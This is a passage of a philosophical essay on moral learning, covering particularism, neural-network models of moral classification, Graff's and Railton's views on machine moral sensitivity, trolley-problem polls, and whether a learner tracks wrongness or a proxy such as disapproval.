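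3. If the items on this list had nothing in common, a person could learn the word "right" only by meeting all of them, which no finite being can do.
4. People do learn the word. After enough examples, they can apply it to cases they have never met.

Therefore the items on the list have something in common, and learners pick it up.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that games seem to have no feature in common, only overlapping resemblances, and particularists can say the same of right acts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that a set of overlapping resemblances is itself a kind of commonality. If one pair of games shares feature F₁, another F₂ and a third F₃, then every game has F₁ or F₂ or F₃. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, replies that some "either-or" commonalities are trivial. For example, everything called "jade" is one of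 two different minerals, jadeite or nephrite. Someone who has seen both can identify more of each, but she can't tell from them whether a third mineral should be called jade. Moral learners often face new cases of this kind, because people keep inventing new forms of cruelty.

Dancy's own reply relies on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on *prototypes*. Rosch found that people recognize a robin as a bird faster than they recognize a penguin as one. On her theory, they have learned the features of a typical bird, such as flying and having feathers, and they count a penguin as a bird because it has enough of them. Dancy suggests that people learn what typical right acts are like and classify less typical ones in the same way.

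Dancy has a good reply to anyone who thinks that all right acts must share a single feature, but it doesn't rule out the kind of pattern that a machine would need. "Has at least four of these six features" is a pattern, and a learner could find it from a modest number of examples even if none of the six features appeared in all of them.

McDowell's followers can object to step 3 on different grounds. They can argue that the acts may seem alike only to people who share certain interests and reactions. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man in colourful clothes dancing in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such performances and notice what they have in common without knowing why they count as pious.

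Tsu also points out that similarity depends on the measure used, and that Jackson, Pettit and Smith do not provide one. Their argument makes it likely that cruel acts are similar by the measure human learners use, but it does not show that a different kind of learner would find them similar.

### Patterns too complex to state

Some philosophers on both sides could accept that there is a pattern too complex for anyone to state as a rule. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could, since they allow that the commonality may be enormously complex. So could particularists whose complaint is that every principle anyone has formulated has exceptions. But those who hold the stronger version of shapelessness could not, because, as Väyrynen stresses, they deny that there is any unifying non-moral similarity, including one too complicated for human thought. Philosophers on both sides would add that a moral principle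 has to *explain* why acts are right or wrong, which an endless list of circumstances does not do.

To track cruelty, a learner needs only a pattern that reliably predicts it. Unlike the principles philosophers want, the pattern doesn't have to be one that anyone can state, and nobody has to know why it holds. Some doubt that people could learn such a pattern. Jay Garfield argues that because the human mind is limited, any pattern people learn must be short and clear. Tsu thinks that Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how anyone learns a pattern that nobody can articulate.

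Artificial neural networks give at least an outline of such an account. A network trained to recognise faces stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, and its designers usually can't turn those weights into a definition of a face. Dancy himself suggested in 1999 that networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without learning principles.

Paul Churchland had been developing a similar idea since the 1980s. At any moment, the activity levels of a network's hidden units can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Training moves the points for similar cases closer together, which divides the space into regions. A learned prototype is the typical point of a region. On this view, someone who has learned what cruelty is has a region for it, and she recognises a new act as cruel when it produces activity close enough to the prototype.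 The false party invitation and the beaten dog could end up near each other even though they look and sound almost nothing alike.

In *Rules*, Churchland argues that human moral knowledge is a skill of this kind. Chimpanzees punish a juvenile that steals food from an infant, though they have no language to state a rule against it. One of his relatives lost all use of language after a stroke, but she still comforted crying children and divided pastries fairly. He also compares morality with basketball, where a player who had memorised 10,000 rules could not find the relevant one in time to use it.

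These examples make it hard to believe that people act well by consulting rules, but they are weaker evidence that no rule describes what people do. Speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without consulting a rule, yet grammar may still be governed by rules. Aunt Betty also had decades to acquire her moral skills before she lost language.

### Networks trained on killing and letting die

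Guarini, whose 2006 network learned from students' intuitions, later built the Moral Case Classifier. It classifies cases in which Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Each description can also include some of six motives and eight consequences. The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and 1 output unit, and it receives a case one phrase at a time. After each phrase, it copies the activity of the hidden units to 24 "context" units, which serve as a working memory while it processes the next phrase. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

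Guarini tried two ways of training the network. In the first, it gave a verdict only at the end of each case. In the second, it also classified the incomplete case as each part arrived, so its verdict could change along the way, much like the person's in the promise example. The second method was always faster, and it trained some networks that the first could not. In the later simulations, Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. He couldn't get the network to learn reliably with fewer than 24 hidden units.

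He then examined how the trained network represented all 326 cases. The permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the direction of greatest variation. Nobody had specified which cases were similar, so the network had learned a measure of similarity as a by-product of learning to classify. Guarini compares this with children, who learn to see similarities between situations although adults rarely point them out in detail.

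One of Guarini's results bears on Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion. Thomson imagined that someone kidnaps you and connects you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. She argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Guarini trained the network to treat letting someone die as permissible when this frees the agent from an imposed burden. The network classified killing for the same reason as impermissible. Yet one of these killing cases was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, by a statistical measure of distance that accounts for each group's spread. The network can therefore represent two cases as similar even when it classifies them differently, which may be why analogies like Thomson's sometimes change people's minds.

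Guarini does not think the network supports Dancy. He argues that its behaviour fits *contributory* standards, on which a feature such as killing always counts against an act, though how heavily depends on the rest of the case. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he had already used similar networks to question Dancy's suggestion. These networks learn without anyone giving them moral rules, but an observer may still be able to use standards of limited length and complexity to describe what they have learned.

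The experiment is limited as evidence that cruelty has a learnable pattern, because Guarini chose the motives and consequences, so the network never had to work out which features of a situation matter. A real observer of the false party invitation has to discover the motive, which is most of the difficulty.

### Graff's argument

Graff's doubt that artificial systems can acquire full moral sensitivity rests on three premises:

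1. Acting rightly across a wide range of situations requires moral sensitivity, which no finite set of rules can capture.
2. Learning this sensitivity from examples, in a way that others can rely on, requires sharing a "form of life" with one's teachers.
3. Artificial systems do not share the human form of life.

The conclusion is that such systems are likely to fall short except in restricted domains.

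Graff supports the first premise with Martha Nussbaum's discussion of friendship. A good friend responds to a particular person and to their shared history, and Nussbaum holds that some of what matters in such a relationship is not repeatable even in principle. Rules have to refer to repeatable features, so they will miss some of what matters. Graff does not go as far as Dancy, since Graff allows that rules can be useful to someone with the sensitivity to apply them.

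If this uniqueness were complete, however, people could not learn from past friendships how to treat a new friend either, because nothing relevant would ever recur. Holism about reasons also assumes that features recur, since the same feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another only if it appears in both. More plausibly, familiar features, such as an old debt or a private joke, combine in more ways than any list could cover. A hand-written set of rules would then fail, but there may still be a complex pattern that a learner could pick up.

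Graff bases the second premise on Wittgenstein's point that examples alone do not settle how to continue them. A form of life is the shared background, including a sense of what is funny or outrageous, that leads people to continue examples in the same way. Graff's evidence that machines may continue them differently comes partly from image recognition. Researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no meaningful change, but a network that had classified it correctly then labelled it a gibbon.

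He also imagines a care robot that looks after a forgetful patient who must not eat gluten. From examples, the robot learns to intervene whenever the patient orders bread. When gluten-free bread comes on the market, the robot stops the patient from buying it too, because it has learned what such foods look like but not why it should intervene.

Graff accepts that a machine might, in principle, do the right thing as often as a good person. His main worry is that nobody could know this in advance. When people correct someone, they judge from her reasons and her tone of voice whether she has understood. With a network, they can judge only from its record, which may be good by luck.

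He therefore recommends limiting such systems to domains where designers can list nearly all the relevant features and state exactly how they matter. His example is disaster triage, the allocation of scarce medical resources among many casualties, for which most countries already use formal procedures. Many other public decisions don't meet these conditions. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of child-benefit fraud, mostly over innocent mistakes. Several politicians and journalists partly blamed the reliance on checklists and algorithms, which they said left officials too little freedom to judge individual cases.

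Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, draw on Aristotle to reach a similar conclusion. They grant, for the sake of argument, that machine learning could produce "nice teenager level morality", meaning reliably good responses to fairly ordinary situations. But they argue that it could not produce practical wisdom, the ability to judge which consideration should prevail when, for instance, honesty conflicts with kindness. They reason that a trained system can act only on probabilities derived from its training set or on rules that someone has given it.

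But a system can use such probabilities to respond to combinations absent from its training set, as Guarini's network did on a small scale. Groff and Symons must also claim that wise judgments follow no pattern a learner could extract, which Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument challenges. If wise people learned from finitely many cases, something about those cases made it possible for them to learn.

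### Learning from records of human life

Large language models are a good test of Graff's second premise because their training consists largely of predicting text that people have written. Graff considers them briefly and concedes that they have learned to produce language, which also seems impossible to reduce to rules. But he thinks morality is harder, because a moral situation includes sights, sounds and shared memories that are difficult to put into a training example. He adds that society changes quickly, so machines will meet situations that their training didn't cover, such as those created by recreational drones.

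Both points have some merit. People seldom write down what everyone in the room can see, and no archive contains the history of a particular friendship. But written records supply much of what Graff says machines lack. A language model's training text includes verdicts such as "wrong", but also reproaches, excuses, apologies and arguments about whether an excuse was good enough. It also contains explanations of what gluten does to people who can't tolerate it and why gluten-free bread is safe for them, so a robot that used such a model would have access to the reasons for its instructions. Tsu's foreigner could likewise read what Chinese writers have said about filial piety.

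This weakens the second premise if it means that a learner must have a human body and upbringing. It does not weaken the more modest claim that a learner must somehow come to group cases roughly as people do. Text is one source of that grouping, though evaluations are needed to determine how far current language models have acquired it. Text is also an imperfect source, because people have written down their prejudices too, and a model can learn from those as easily as from their better judgments.

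Language models make Graff's worry about evidence harder to answer in one respect. He thought people could not correct a network by talking to it or asking it to imagine someone else's point of view. People can now do both with a language model, and it will often give reasons and acknowledge its mistake. From a person, such a reply is some evidence that she has understood. But a language model has learned from many examples what people write when they have understood a correction, so it might produce the same words whether or not it will do better next time. A better test is to change the case in ways the conversation did not mention, for example by offering the patient a gluten-free loaf and then a soup thickened with wheat flour.

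## Railton and Greene on trusting learned moral intuitions

Even if cruelty forms a pattern that people can learn, a particular person may have learned it badly. Katherine's outrage at two men kissing is also a trained response. So someone who strongly feels that an act is wrong, but can't say why, has to decide how far to trust that feeling. Philosophers call such feelings moral intuitions.

Peter Railton and Joshua Greene agree on much of the psychology, including that people learn most of their moral intuitions from experience. Railton is fairly optimistic about the resulting intuitions. Greene calls their disagreement one of emphasis, but he thinks people give their moral intuitions "way too much credit".

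### Railton's case for learned intuitions

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, argued that the affective system, the part of the mind that produces feelings and evaluations, is a flexible learning system. Many psychologists have instead described intuitions as fast, automatic reactions. One of Railton's examples, which Greene retells, is a defence lawyer in a murder trial who has very strong evidence but a growing sense that she isn't reaching the jury. She drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart, and wins. Her feeling drew on years of experience with people, and it led her to break a habit, which a simple reflex would be unlikely to do.

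A set of cues with values attached could not produce a response like the lawyer's. In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) argues that people have causal and evaluative models, which represent how situations, people and actions work and how good or bad the possible outcomes are. His account therefore relies mainly on model-based learning. Rats appear to use such models to find their way. When a rat reaches a fork in a maze it has explored, activity in its mental map moves along each path ahead. While it rests, the same map can generate short cuts it has never taken. Railton thinks people explore social life in a similar way, by imagining what an act would lead to, how it would look to others, and how they themselves would feel afterwards.

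Recordings from single neurons in animals indicate that the brain tracks risk and reward separately, then combines them to compare options. Railton argues that in people, affect combines information from many sources, then redirects attention, memory and motivation to deal with the situation. The lawyer's unease might reflect a juror's folded arms, a long silence and a dozen earlier trials, though she notices only the unease.

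An intuition can therefore be sensible even when the people who have it can't defend it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of birth control, and feel closer afterwards. Most people condemned this, and many still did after admitting they had no good reason. Railton changes the story so that the brother and sister play Russian roulette and neither is hurt. Everyone can see that this is wrong because the two took a terrible risk for fun. Haidt's subjects may likewise have been responding to the risk of psychological harm, which the siblings took even though no harm resulted.

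Railton's evidence that people learn such models comes largely from studies of infants. By about nine months, infants can infer people's goals from their behaviour. By twelve months, they can distinguish an adult who is unwilling to do something from one who is unable to. At sixteen months, they pay extra attention to adults who call things by the wrong name, and as they grow older they become more willing to believe a reliable stranger than a less reliable caregiver. Infants depend on other people for nearly everything, so they have strong reason to predict what people will do. They predict better if they represent goals and beliefs that differ from their own.

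The same incentive pushes children towards a kind of impartiality. An adult's favourites may change, so it helps a child to notice favouritism even when she gains from it.

Some of children's later behavior is hard to explain as obedience. Across a range of cultures, three- and four-year-olds question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or causes undue harm, and they give that as their reason. They try to stop one person from wronging another. If an adult unfairly punishes a child they have been working with, they share their own rewards with that child to make up for it. From about age six, some children in meat-eating families refuse to eat meat, and they cite animal suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do.

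If adult approval and disapproval were the only teaching signal, these objections would be hard to explain. In the earlier example of blocking, a child who had learned that disapproval predicts punishment learned nothing about harm itself. Real children evidently do learn about harm, probably in part because another person's distress is itself a teaching signal. At nine or ten months, infants begin to show concern for someone in distress, whereas younger infants mostly become upset themselves. An inborn aversion to others' suffering could also explain some of this, and Railton accepts that innate dispositions may contribute. The evidence against such an aversion is weaker than the evidence against the idea that children simply absorb the rules of the adults around them.

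### The classroom polls

Railton also polled students in his ethics lectures at the University of Michigan about trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone acts in a way that kills one other person.

- In Switch, pulling a lever sends the trolley onto a sidetrack, where it kills one worker.
- In Loop, the sidetrack rejoins the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits a large worker on the loop.
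- In Footbridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path.
- In Beckon, a large man across the track can't see the trolley. If someone beckons to him, he will step forward, and his body will stop it.
- In Wave, someone waves the five workers off the track. A sixth worker sees the gesture too, steps onto the track and dies.

Most people approve of acting in Switch and Loop but not in Footbridge. They can't simply be objecting to the use of a person as a means, because Loop also uses the large worker as a means. Greene and his colleagues found that people react especially badly to harm that someone inflicts with his own muscular force, and this is a popular explanation of the three verdicts. Railton devised Beckon and Wave to test it. Neither case involves such force, and the gestures are nearly the same.

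Another case, Bus, involves muscular force. A suicide bomber is running towards a crowded bus just as you and a large man are getting off. You will survive whatever you do. If you shove the man into the bomber, both will die on the pavement while the doors close and protect everyone else. If you don't, the bomber will kill himself and five passengers.

Railton also asked the students whether they would trust a roommate or friend more, the same or less after learning that this person had acted. The table gives the typical verdicts he reported in 2020, except for the Bus figure, which comes from a single class reported in his 2017 paper. The answers about trust also come from the 2017 paper.

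| Case | Usual verdict | Trust more | Trust the same | Trust less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | about 80% would pull the lever | 26% | 56% | 18% |
| Footbridge | about 75% would not push | 0% | 21% | 78% |
| Beckon | 60 to 70% would not beckon | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Wave | 70 to 90% would wave | 20% | 68% | 13% |
| Bus | 70% would push | 41% | 39% | 20% |

In Loop, about 80% would pull the lever, and the answers about trust were much the same as in Switch. Railton says the pattern of trust has been similar in every year he has polled.

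Railton's explanation is that the students were judging people as well as acts. When they imagined pushing or beckoning, they asked themselves, probably without noticing, what kind of person could do that. Someone who can smile at a stranger and wave him to his death must be unusually callous. Pulling a lever in an emergency is also terrible, but a person with ordinary feelings could bring herself to do it.

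The students' other answers fit this reading. In Beckon, 65% said that the man who would die was the person closest to them in imagination, compared with 16% in Wave. Railton suggests this is because the plan works only if the man trusts the gesture. He also asked the students how they would feel if they later approached the victim's family. For Switch, Loop and Wave they mostly expected regret and guilt, which people usually feel about what they have done, and some thought the family might understand. For Footbridge and Beckon they expected regret and shame, which people usually feel about what they are, and they had little hope of being understood.

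The students' distrust of the beckoner seems to have involved more than disapproval of the act. In the 2017 data, 58% said that one should not beckon, but 79% would trust the beckoner less. If roughly the same students answered both questions, at least a fifth of the class lost trust in someone for doing what they themselves had endorsed.

Several studies also link willingness to push in Footbridge to higher psychopathy and lower altruism scores, so the distrust may be partly accurate. Conway and colleagues qualified this in 2018, arguing that such judgments do reflect concern for the greater good.

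Railton acknowledges that the polls were "hardly controlled experiments". Students saw the class's answers after each question and discussed the cases over a term, and he did not randomise the order. The classes were also small. In the 2017 data, 22 of 38 students rejected beckoning, which is too small a majority to rule out an even split in the wider student population. The contrast with Wave is better supported, since 42% would beckon and 87% would wave.

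Another set of answers shows how quickly an intuition can change. Railton asked students whether a self-driving car should swerve into a wall to avoid five pedestrians, killing its passenger. At first only 38% said yes. He then asked whose position they had imagined themselves in, and two-thirds said the passenger's. When he repeated the original question, 57% said yes, and a week later 63% did. Railton thinks the verdict changed because a car has no character to judge, so the students could think about which general rule they wanted. They may also have noticed that they had considered the case from only one person's position, or they may have followed their classmates.

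### Greene's two conditions

In his reply, Greene accepts that moral intuitions come from sophisticated learning, but he distinguishes how flexible an intuition is while it is forming from how flexible it is when someone uses it. A person whose horror of violence formed over decades of varied experience may be unable to stop feeling it when an unusual case calls for a different response, though she can overrule it.

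According to Greene, learning produces good intuitions only if the learner's cases are representative, meaning sufficiently like those in which she will later use the intuitions. Her feedback must also match the right values, whether it comes from a teacher or from her own brain. Greene compares this to learning to fish. Years of fishing in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. And a student whose instructor doesn't know which fish are worth catching will learn to catch the wrong ones wherever she fishes.

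To illustrate bad feedback, Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a poison it cannot detect. The poison builds up slowly and eventually kills the rat, but the rat enjoys every meal. The rat's sample of cases is fine, since each meal is just like the ones before, but its brain rewards it for eating something deadly.

More experience won't help this rat. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, its prediction error shrinks towards zero as it learns exactly how much it will enjoy the food, but a low prediction error shows only that a learner can predict its feedback. A model-based rat would also die unless it found out about the poison. Greene points out that if the rat understood English, someone could tell it about the poison, and it could add that fact to its model. A model-free rat would have to feel sick after eating before it changed its habits.

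### Disputes between groups

Greene thinks everyday moral life within a group usually meets both conditions. From childhood, people see what happens when someone lies, steals or hits, and the reactions of others mostly teach them to put the group's interests ahead of their own. Railton's lawyer is good at reading a jury because she has practiced so much and has so often learned whether she succeeded.

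Disputes between groups, such as those over abortion, capital punishment and the distribution of wealth, are different because they arise partly from communities rewarding different reactions. Even on a factual question such as climate change, a good social learner may mainly discover which answer her neighbours like to hear. Greene adds that when intuitions conflict, at least half of them must be wrong. That is true if we count each side once, but not if we count each person's intuition, since nine people in ten might share the correct one. Still, the people on the wrong side may feel just as certain, so the strength of a feeling is little help in deciding which side is right.

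Greene also changes Railton's story of the trial, in which a lawyer defends a member of a disadvantaged minority by appealing to the jury's sense of justice. In Greene's version, the prosecutor is even better at reading people. He subtly stirs up the jurors' racial fears, and they convict an innocent man. The prosecutor has learned at least as much about people as the defence lawyer, but he uses that knowledge to do wrong. So a detailed model of other people's minds is not enough for moral sensitivity, although it may be necessary.

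Railton also recognises that social learning can produce prejudice, but he explains it somewhat differently. Unconscious bias seems to become fully established only at about age six. It tends to favour high-status groups, and children from stigmatised groups often acquire negative stereotypes of their own group. Simple loyalty to their own group would not produce this pattern. Railton concludes that children learn the social hierarchy from a skewed sample of experience, and that a better sample can correct it. The most effective programmes have people from different groups work together on a shared goal, which can reduce unconscious bias even in people who still express prejudice openly.

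The rapid change in attitudes to homosexuality gives some support to both views. Railton attributes it to the growing number of gay people who lived openly, which made others realise they already knew and worked with gay people. Greene finds this plausible but suspects the case is unusual. Gay children are born into hostile families as well as friendly ones, whereas a white couple with strong racial prejudices will not unexpectedly have a black child. Katherine's attitude might therefore change if her brother came out. But if she meets only people who share her outrage, all her feedback will confirm it.

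### Footbridge and other unusual cases

Greene uses the distinction between model-free and model-based learning to explain the verdict on Footbridge. Violence nearly always has bad results for the victim and for the attacker, who can expect punishment. Through model-free learning, people therefore come to attach a negative value directly to violence, and that value doesn't change when a philosopher stipulates that this push will save five lives. A model-based calculation that simply counted lives would favour pushing, with a net gain of four.

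Railton describes an experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues that makes this easier to believe. People disliked pointing a heavy fake gun at an experimenter's face and pulling the trigger, and they disliked hammering on a trouser leg that contained only a plastic pipe, even though they knew they would hurt nobody.

Greene thinks philosophers often rely on intuitions about cases that those intuitions weren't trained on. Critics of utilitarianism, for example, imagine a society in which slavery produces the most happiness overall. Greene asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half her life in order to own one for the other half. If not, a world in which slavery maximised happiness would be very unlike ours, and feelings about real slavery would be a poor guide to it. This also casts doubt on the lesson of Hutton's story about Fred. *Roots* portrays slavery as it actually was,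 which Fred's utilitarian theory could already condemn. Greene could say that Fred's horror was fitting but gave him no evidence about the strange circumstances in which his theory would permit slavery.

This diagnosis has to assume that consequences are what matter, because the philosopher made Footbridge unlike ordinary cases of violence by reversing the consequences. If deliberately killing an innocent person is instead wrong in itself, Footbridge is an ordinary case of a familiar wrong, and the intuition works as it should. Greene is a consequentialist, meaning he believes that the rightness of an act ultimately depends only on its consequences. His account explains how people could come to object to pushing even if pushing were right, but it can't show that pushing is right without a premise about what makes acts right.

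### Whether Beckon counts against Greene

Beckon counts against any version of Greene's account that relies on muscular force. The person who beckons never touches the victim, yet the verdicts resemble those in Footbridge. In Bus, one person violently shoves another, and most students approve. Greene discusses Bus in a footnote and suggests that the push may still cause a negative reaction that people easily overrule in that setting. He also accepts that emotional responses may depend on features other than action, intention and force.

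His 2017 paper does not discuss Beckon, but it suggests an answer. People might have a stored negative value for luring someone into danger, perhaps from childhood, when adults punish dangerous tricks severely. This value could not attach to the gesture alone, because waving seems acceptable in Wave. The cue would have to be something like "getting a person to trust me so that he will die". A learner needs a model of intentions and beliefs to detect that cue, but the cue could then trigger an old, stored evaluation. Prinz's calibration files, which contain judgments as well as sights and smells, would allow for this. On this account, Railton is right about how people recognise the act, and Greene is right that the response ignores the unusual benefit.

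Greene could also accept Railton's explanation in full and remain just as sceptical. Even if the students do work out what kind of person would beckon, they learned their model of character in ordinary life, where anyone who lures another person to his death is almost certainly a murderer. This makes it reasonable to distrust the roommate, but it doesn't settle whether one person or five should die. Greene says that intuitions about such cases give the "right answers to the wrong questions". Railton comes close to agreeing, since he doesn't think that a bad trait of character is a decisive reason to let five people die. He defends the students by arguing that their reluctance is more than an unthinking habit.

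Railton has another argument against the model-free account. He suggests that if the response to Footbridge were only a stored value, it should have faded in philosophers by now, just as a man who keeps flicking the switch for a dead cellar light will eventually lose the habit. Philosophers have spent decades on the case, yet pushing still seems much worse to them than pulling the lever.

But stored values change through new outcomes. The man with the cellar light experiences failure each time he flicks the switch, while a philosopher who thinks about Footbridge for thirty years never experiences pushing someone and seeing five people survive. A model-free account can therefore explain why the feeling against pushing lasts. In one of Railton's courses, the share of students who said that one should push rose from 41% at the start to 56% by the end. The discussion apparently led some of them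 to overrule the feeling. Greene would expect this, but Railton can explain it too.

An experiment could vary only whether the plan exploits the victim's trust, keeping the gesture and the number of deaths the same. If the verdicts changed, muscular force could not explain the change. The result would not show whether the evaluation was stored or freshly worked out, because betrayal can matter on both accounts.

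### From good learning to justified trust

Philosophers disagree widely about how much weight intuitions deserve. Allman and Woodward (2008), in *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, contrast Peter Singer, who thinks intuitions may be little more than misinformation and bias, with Frances Kamm, who treats agreement with intuition as close to a requirement for an acceptable moral theory. In the earlier *Moral intuition* (2007), Woodward and Allman proposed that moral intuitions belong to a larger family of social intuitions. Learning shapes these intuitions, and they guide people through complex, uncertain and fast-changing dealings with others. They are useful when someone can't calculate all the consequences first, such as when deciding in the middle of an argument whether a friend is joking or hurt.

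*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* grants Railton, Woodward and Allman that sophisticated, rational learning systems produce moral intuitions. But it denies that this entitles philosophers to use their intuitions in arguments without giving reasons to think them trustworthy.

The poisoned food shows why the inference fails, since a rat could learn optimally from its feedback and still be wrong about what is good for it. An expert chess player has better grounds for trusting her intuitions, because she has won and lost many games and the results don't depend on her opinion. Daniel Kahneman studied bad intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein studied good intuitive judgment. In a 2009 passage that Greene quotes, they agreed that judging an intuition's reliability requires asking whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn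 its regularities.

Moral learners get some independent feedback. They can find out that a remark hurt someone, or that a colleague they thought was lazy was actually ill. But no later outcome shows whether saving five lives outweighs a betrayal, and people who try to check one moral intuition usually have to rely on other intuitions.

Railton's answer starts from the fact that all learning needs some initial trust. An infant who refused to rely on her eyes until she had proof that they were accurate could never get that proof, because she would need her eyes to collect it. She has to trust them provisionally and learn from her mistakes. Railton compares moral intuition with perception, and in 2014 he wrote that both give only provisional justification. He also warned that unrepresentative or biased experience will produce biased responses, and he recommends that people discuss their intuitions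 with others whose experience differs.

This is a good reason to start with some trust in moral intuitions, but not to keep trusting them where correction is rare. Hutton has since argued that people with unreliable emotions can still form reliable moral beliefs if they notice defeaters, which are signs that a response should not be trusted in the case at hand. Examples include unease about one's own anger and a friend's look of surprise, though nobody in Katherine's community would look surprised.

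### Railton's proposal for machines

Railton draws on this account of human learning to suggest how machines might become morally sensitive. Like Graff, he doubts that programmers could write the necessary principles into them. Philosophers disagree about the principles, and even with an agreed list, someone would still have to judge when circumstances have changed so much that a promise no longer binds. W. D. Ross, whose list of basic duties is perhaps the closest that moral theory comes to common sense, gave no strict rule for ranking them when they conflict and relied on intuition instead. Railton also does not want machines simply to adopt the preferences of the people they meet, because three-year-olds already do better than that.

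He proposes that machines learn through social cooperation. They would start out curious and trust others by default, though bad experiences could reduce that trust. They could watch people and predict what will happen in the next second, then the next minute, which would push them to represent goals and beliefs, as infants do. They could also work as apprentices and partners on shared tasks. A self-driving car in a crowded car park at holiday time, for example, has to learn when to give way, when to insist, and how to read other drivers' intentions. He thinks none of this requires human feelings. He also thinks machines should be able to suspend a goal and ask for advice when evidence of harm builds up.

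Shared work would expose a machine to a much wider range of situations than a set of labelled examples, so the proposal partly meets Greene's demand for representative cases. But partners reward behaviour that suits them, which may not be the right behaviour, and the car in the car park will learn little about people it affects but never interacts with. Animals and future generations can't refuse to cooperate with a machine that ignores them. Children who give up meat show that a learner can extend concern beyond its partners, but Railton does not explain how a machine would do so, and he says that he has no expertise in how artificial moral learning should proceed.

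A machine could also learn to predict people very well and use that skill against them, like Greene's prosecutor. Railton notes that manipulative people can prosper for a long time by exploiting others' trust. He replies that no known human community consists mainly of such people, and that cooperative communities learn more in the long run. For example, self-driving cars that pool their data would become safe sooner than cars that each kept it for their own advantage. But a single car might do even better by using everyone else's data and withholding its own, so its designers could not rely on the benefits of cooperation alone to make it cooperate.

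## Whether the learned response tracks value or a proxy

A machine that worked alongside people, as Railton proposes, would learn about right and wrong from signs such as angry faces, complaints and apologies. If it judges well after some years, it may have learned to detect either wrongness itself or a sign that usually accompanied wrongness during its training. A sceptic may worry that the feedback cannot distinguish these cases. If a moral property and its sign occur together in every training case, a learner will give the same answers, receive the same feedback and make the same prediction errors whichever one it follows. Which one the machine follows must then depend on something else, such as how conspicuous each one is or what the machine can represent.

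### A learner that follows disapproval

Most signs are imperfect. Suppose onlookers' disapproval matches wrongness in 95% of a learner's training cases. If the learner marks an act as wrong whenever onlookers disapprove, it scores 95%.

Its designers then give it 1,000 new cases, half involving wrong acts and half innocent ones. Disapproval accompanies 40% of the wrong acts and 10% of the innocent ones. These cases might come from an office where people cheat each other mostly in private emails and colleagues sometimes frown at harmless habits. The table compares the results, assuming that the training set also had 1,000 cases, half involving wrong acts, and that its mismatches were split equally between wrong and innocent acts.

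| | Training | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong acts caught | 475 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Innocent acts cleared | 475 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Overall score | 95% | 65% |
| Share of "wrong" verdicts that are correct | 95% | 80% |

The learner's disapproval is still informative, since tossing a coin would score about 50%. When the learner condemns an act, it is right four times out of five. Most of its errors are the 300 wrong acts that it fails to condemn.

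A second, hypothetical learner detects wrongness itself but errs at random in one case out of twenty. It scores about 95% in both settings. Someone who saw only the training scores could not tell the two learners apart.

The 50 training cases in which disapproval and wrongness did not coincide contain the missing information, provided that the feedback was accurate. Each one gives the disapproval-follower a prediction error. But if those cases differ from the others in people's motives, which are hard to detect, the learner may never find out what they have in common and may treat them as noise. More such cases would help, as they do with blocking.

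A fall in the score does not prove that a learner was using a proxy. A learner that judged acts by their motives would also do worse in an office where people hid their motives well. A better test is to present the same act twice, once with a frowning crowd and once with a smiling one, because a learner that follows disapproval will change its verdict.

Each such test rules out only one proxy, and there are indefinitely many, so a sceptic can always suggest another. The same is true when we test whether a child has learned the word "dog", yet few people doubt that children can learn what dogs are. The worry becomes serious when someone can name a specific proxy that the learner could easily have picked up and that will stop tracking value where people intend to use the learner.

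### What the response represents

The disapproval-follower makes 350 mistakes in the 1,000 office cases if its response means "this is wrong", but none if the response means "people here disapprove".

According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, the most popular way to explain how a physical state can be about something appeals to correlation. On a simple version, a state represents whatever reliably causes it or correlates with it. The follower's response accompanies disapproval every time and wrongness less often, so on this version it represents disapproval. But it correlates just as well with frowns, and with the patterns that frowns make in a camera's image. Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones point out in *Do Emotions Represent Values?* that causal dispositions alone do not distinguish near causes from distant ones, and leave no room for misrepresentation. If an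 actor's pretended frown triggers the response, then the response represents pretended frowns too.

Other accounts appeal to function, which does allow for mistakes. On these accounts, a state represents what it has the function of detecting, and it can fail to detect it, just as a heart can fail to pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that defenders of these accounts regard standards of proper function as descriptive. A biologist can identify a failing heart without making a moral judgment about it.

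Prinz holds that a mental state represents something if that thing reliably causes it and if evolution or learning set the state up to detect it. Ballard (2024), in *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value*, quotes Prinz's comparison with the radar detectors some drivers use. The beep represents police radar because police radar reliably sets it off and the device is made to detect it. If an automatic door sets it off, that is a false alarm. On Prinz's view, fear registers changes in the body, but it represents danger. Pineda (2012) explains why Prinz does not say that fear represents the bodily changes. Frightened people run away from the thing that frightens them, and it would make little sense to run because of changes in their own bodies.

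What the disapproval-follower's response represents then depends on who supplied its feedback. If an accurate judge did, the response survived training because it usually matched wrongness, so its function is arguably to detect wrongness and it makes 350 mistakes. If the onlookers did, its function is to detect disapproval and it makes no mistakes. Two learners with identical weights could therefore represent different things because of their histories, though an engineer who only wants to predict their behaviour could ignore the difference.

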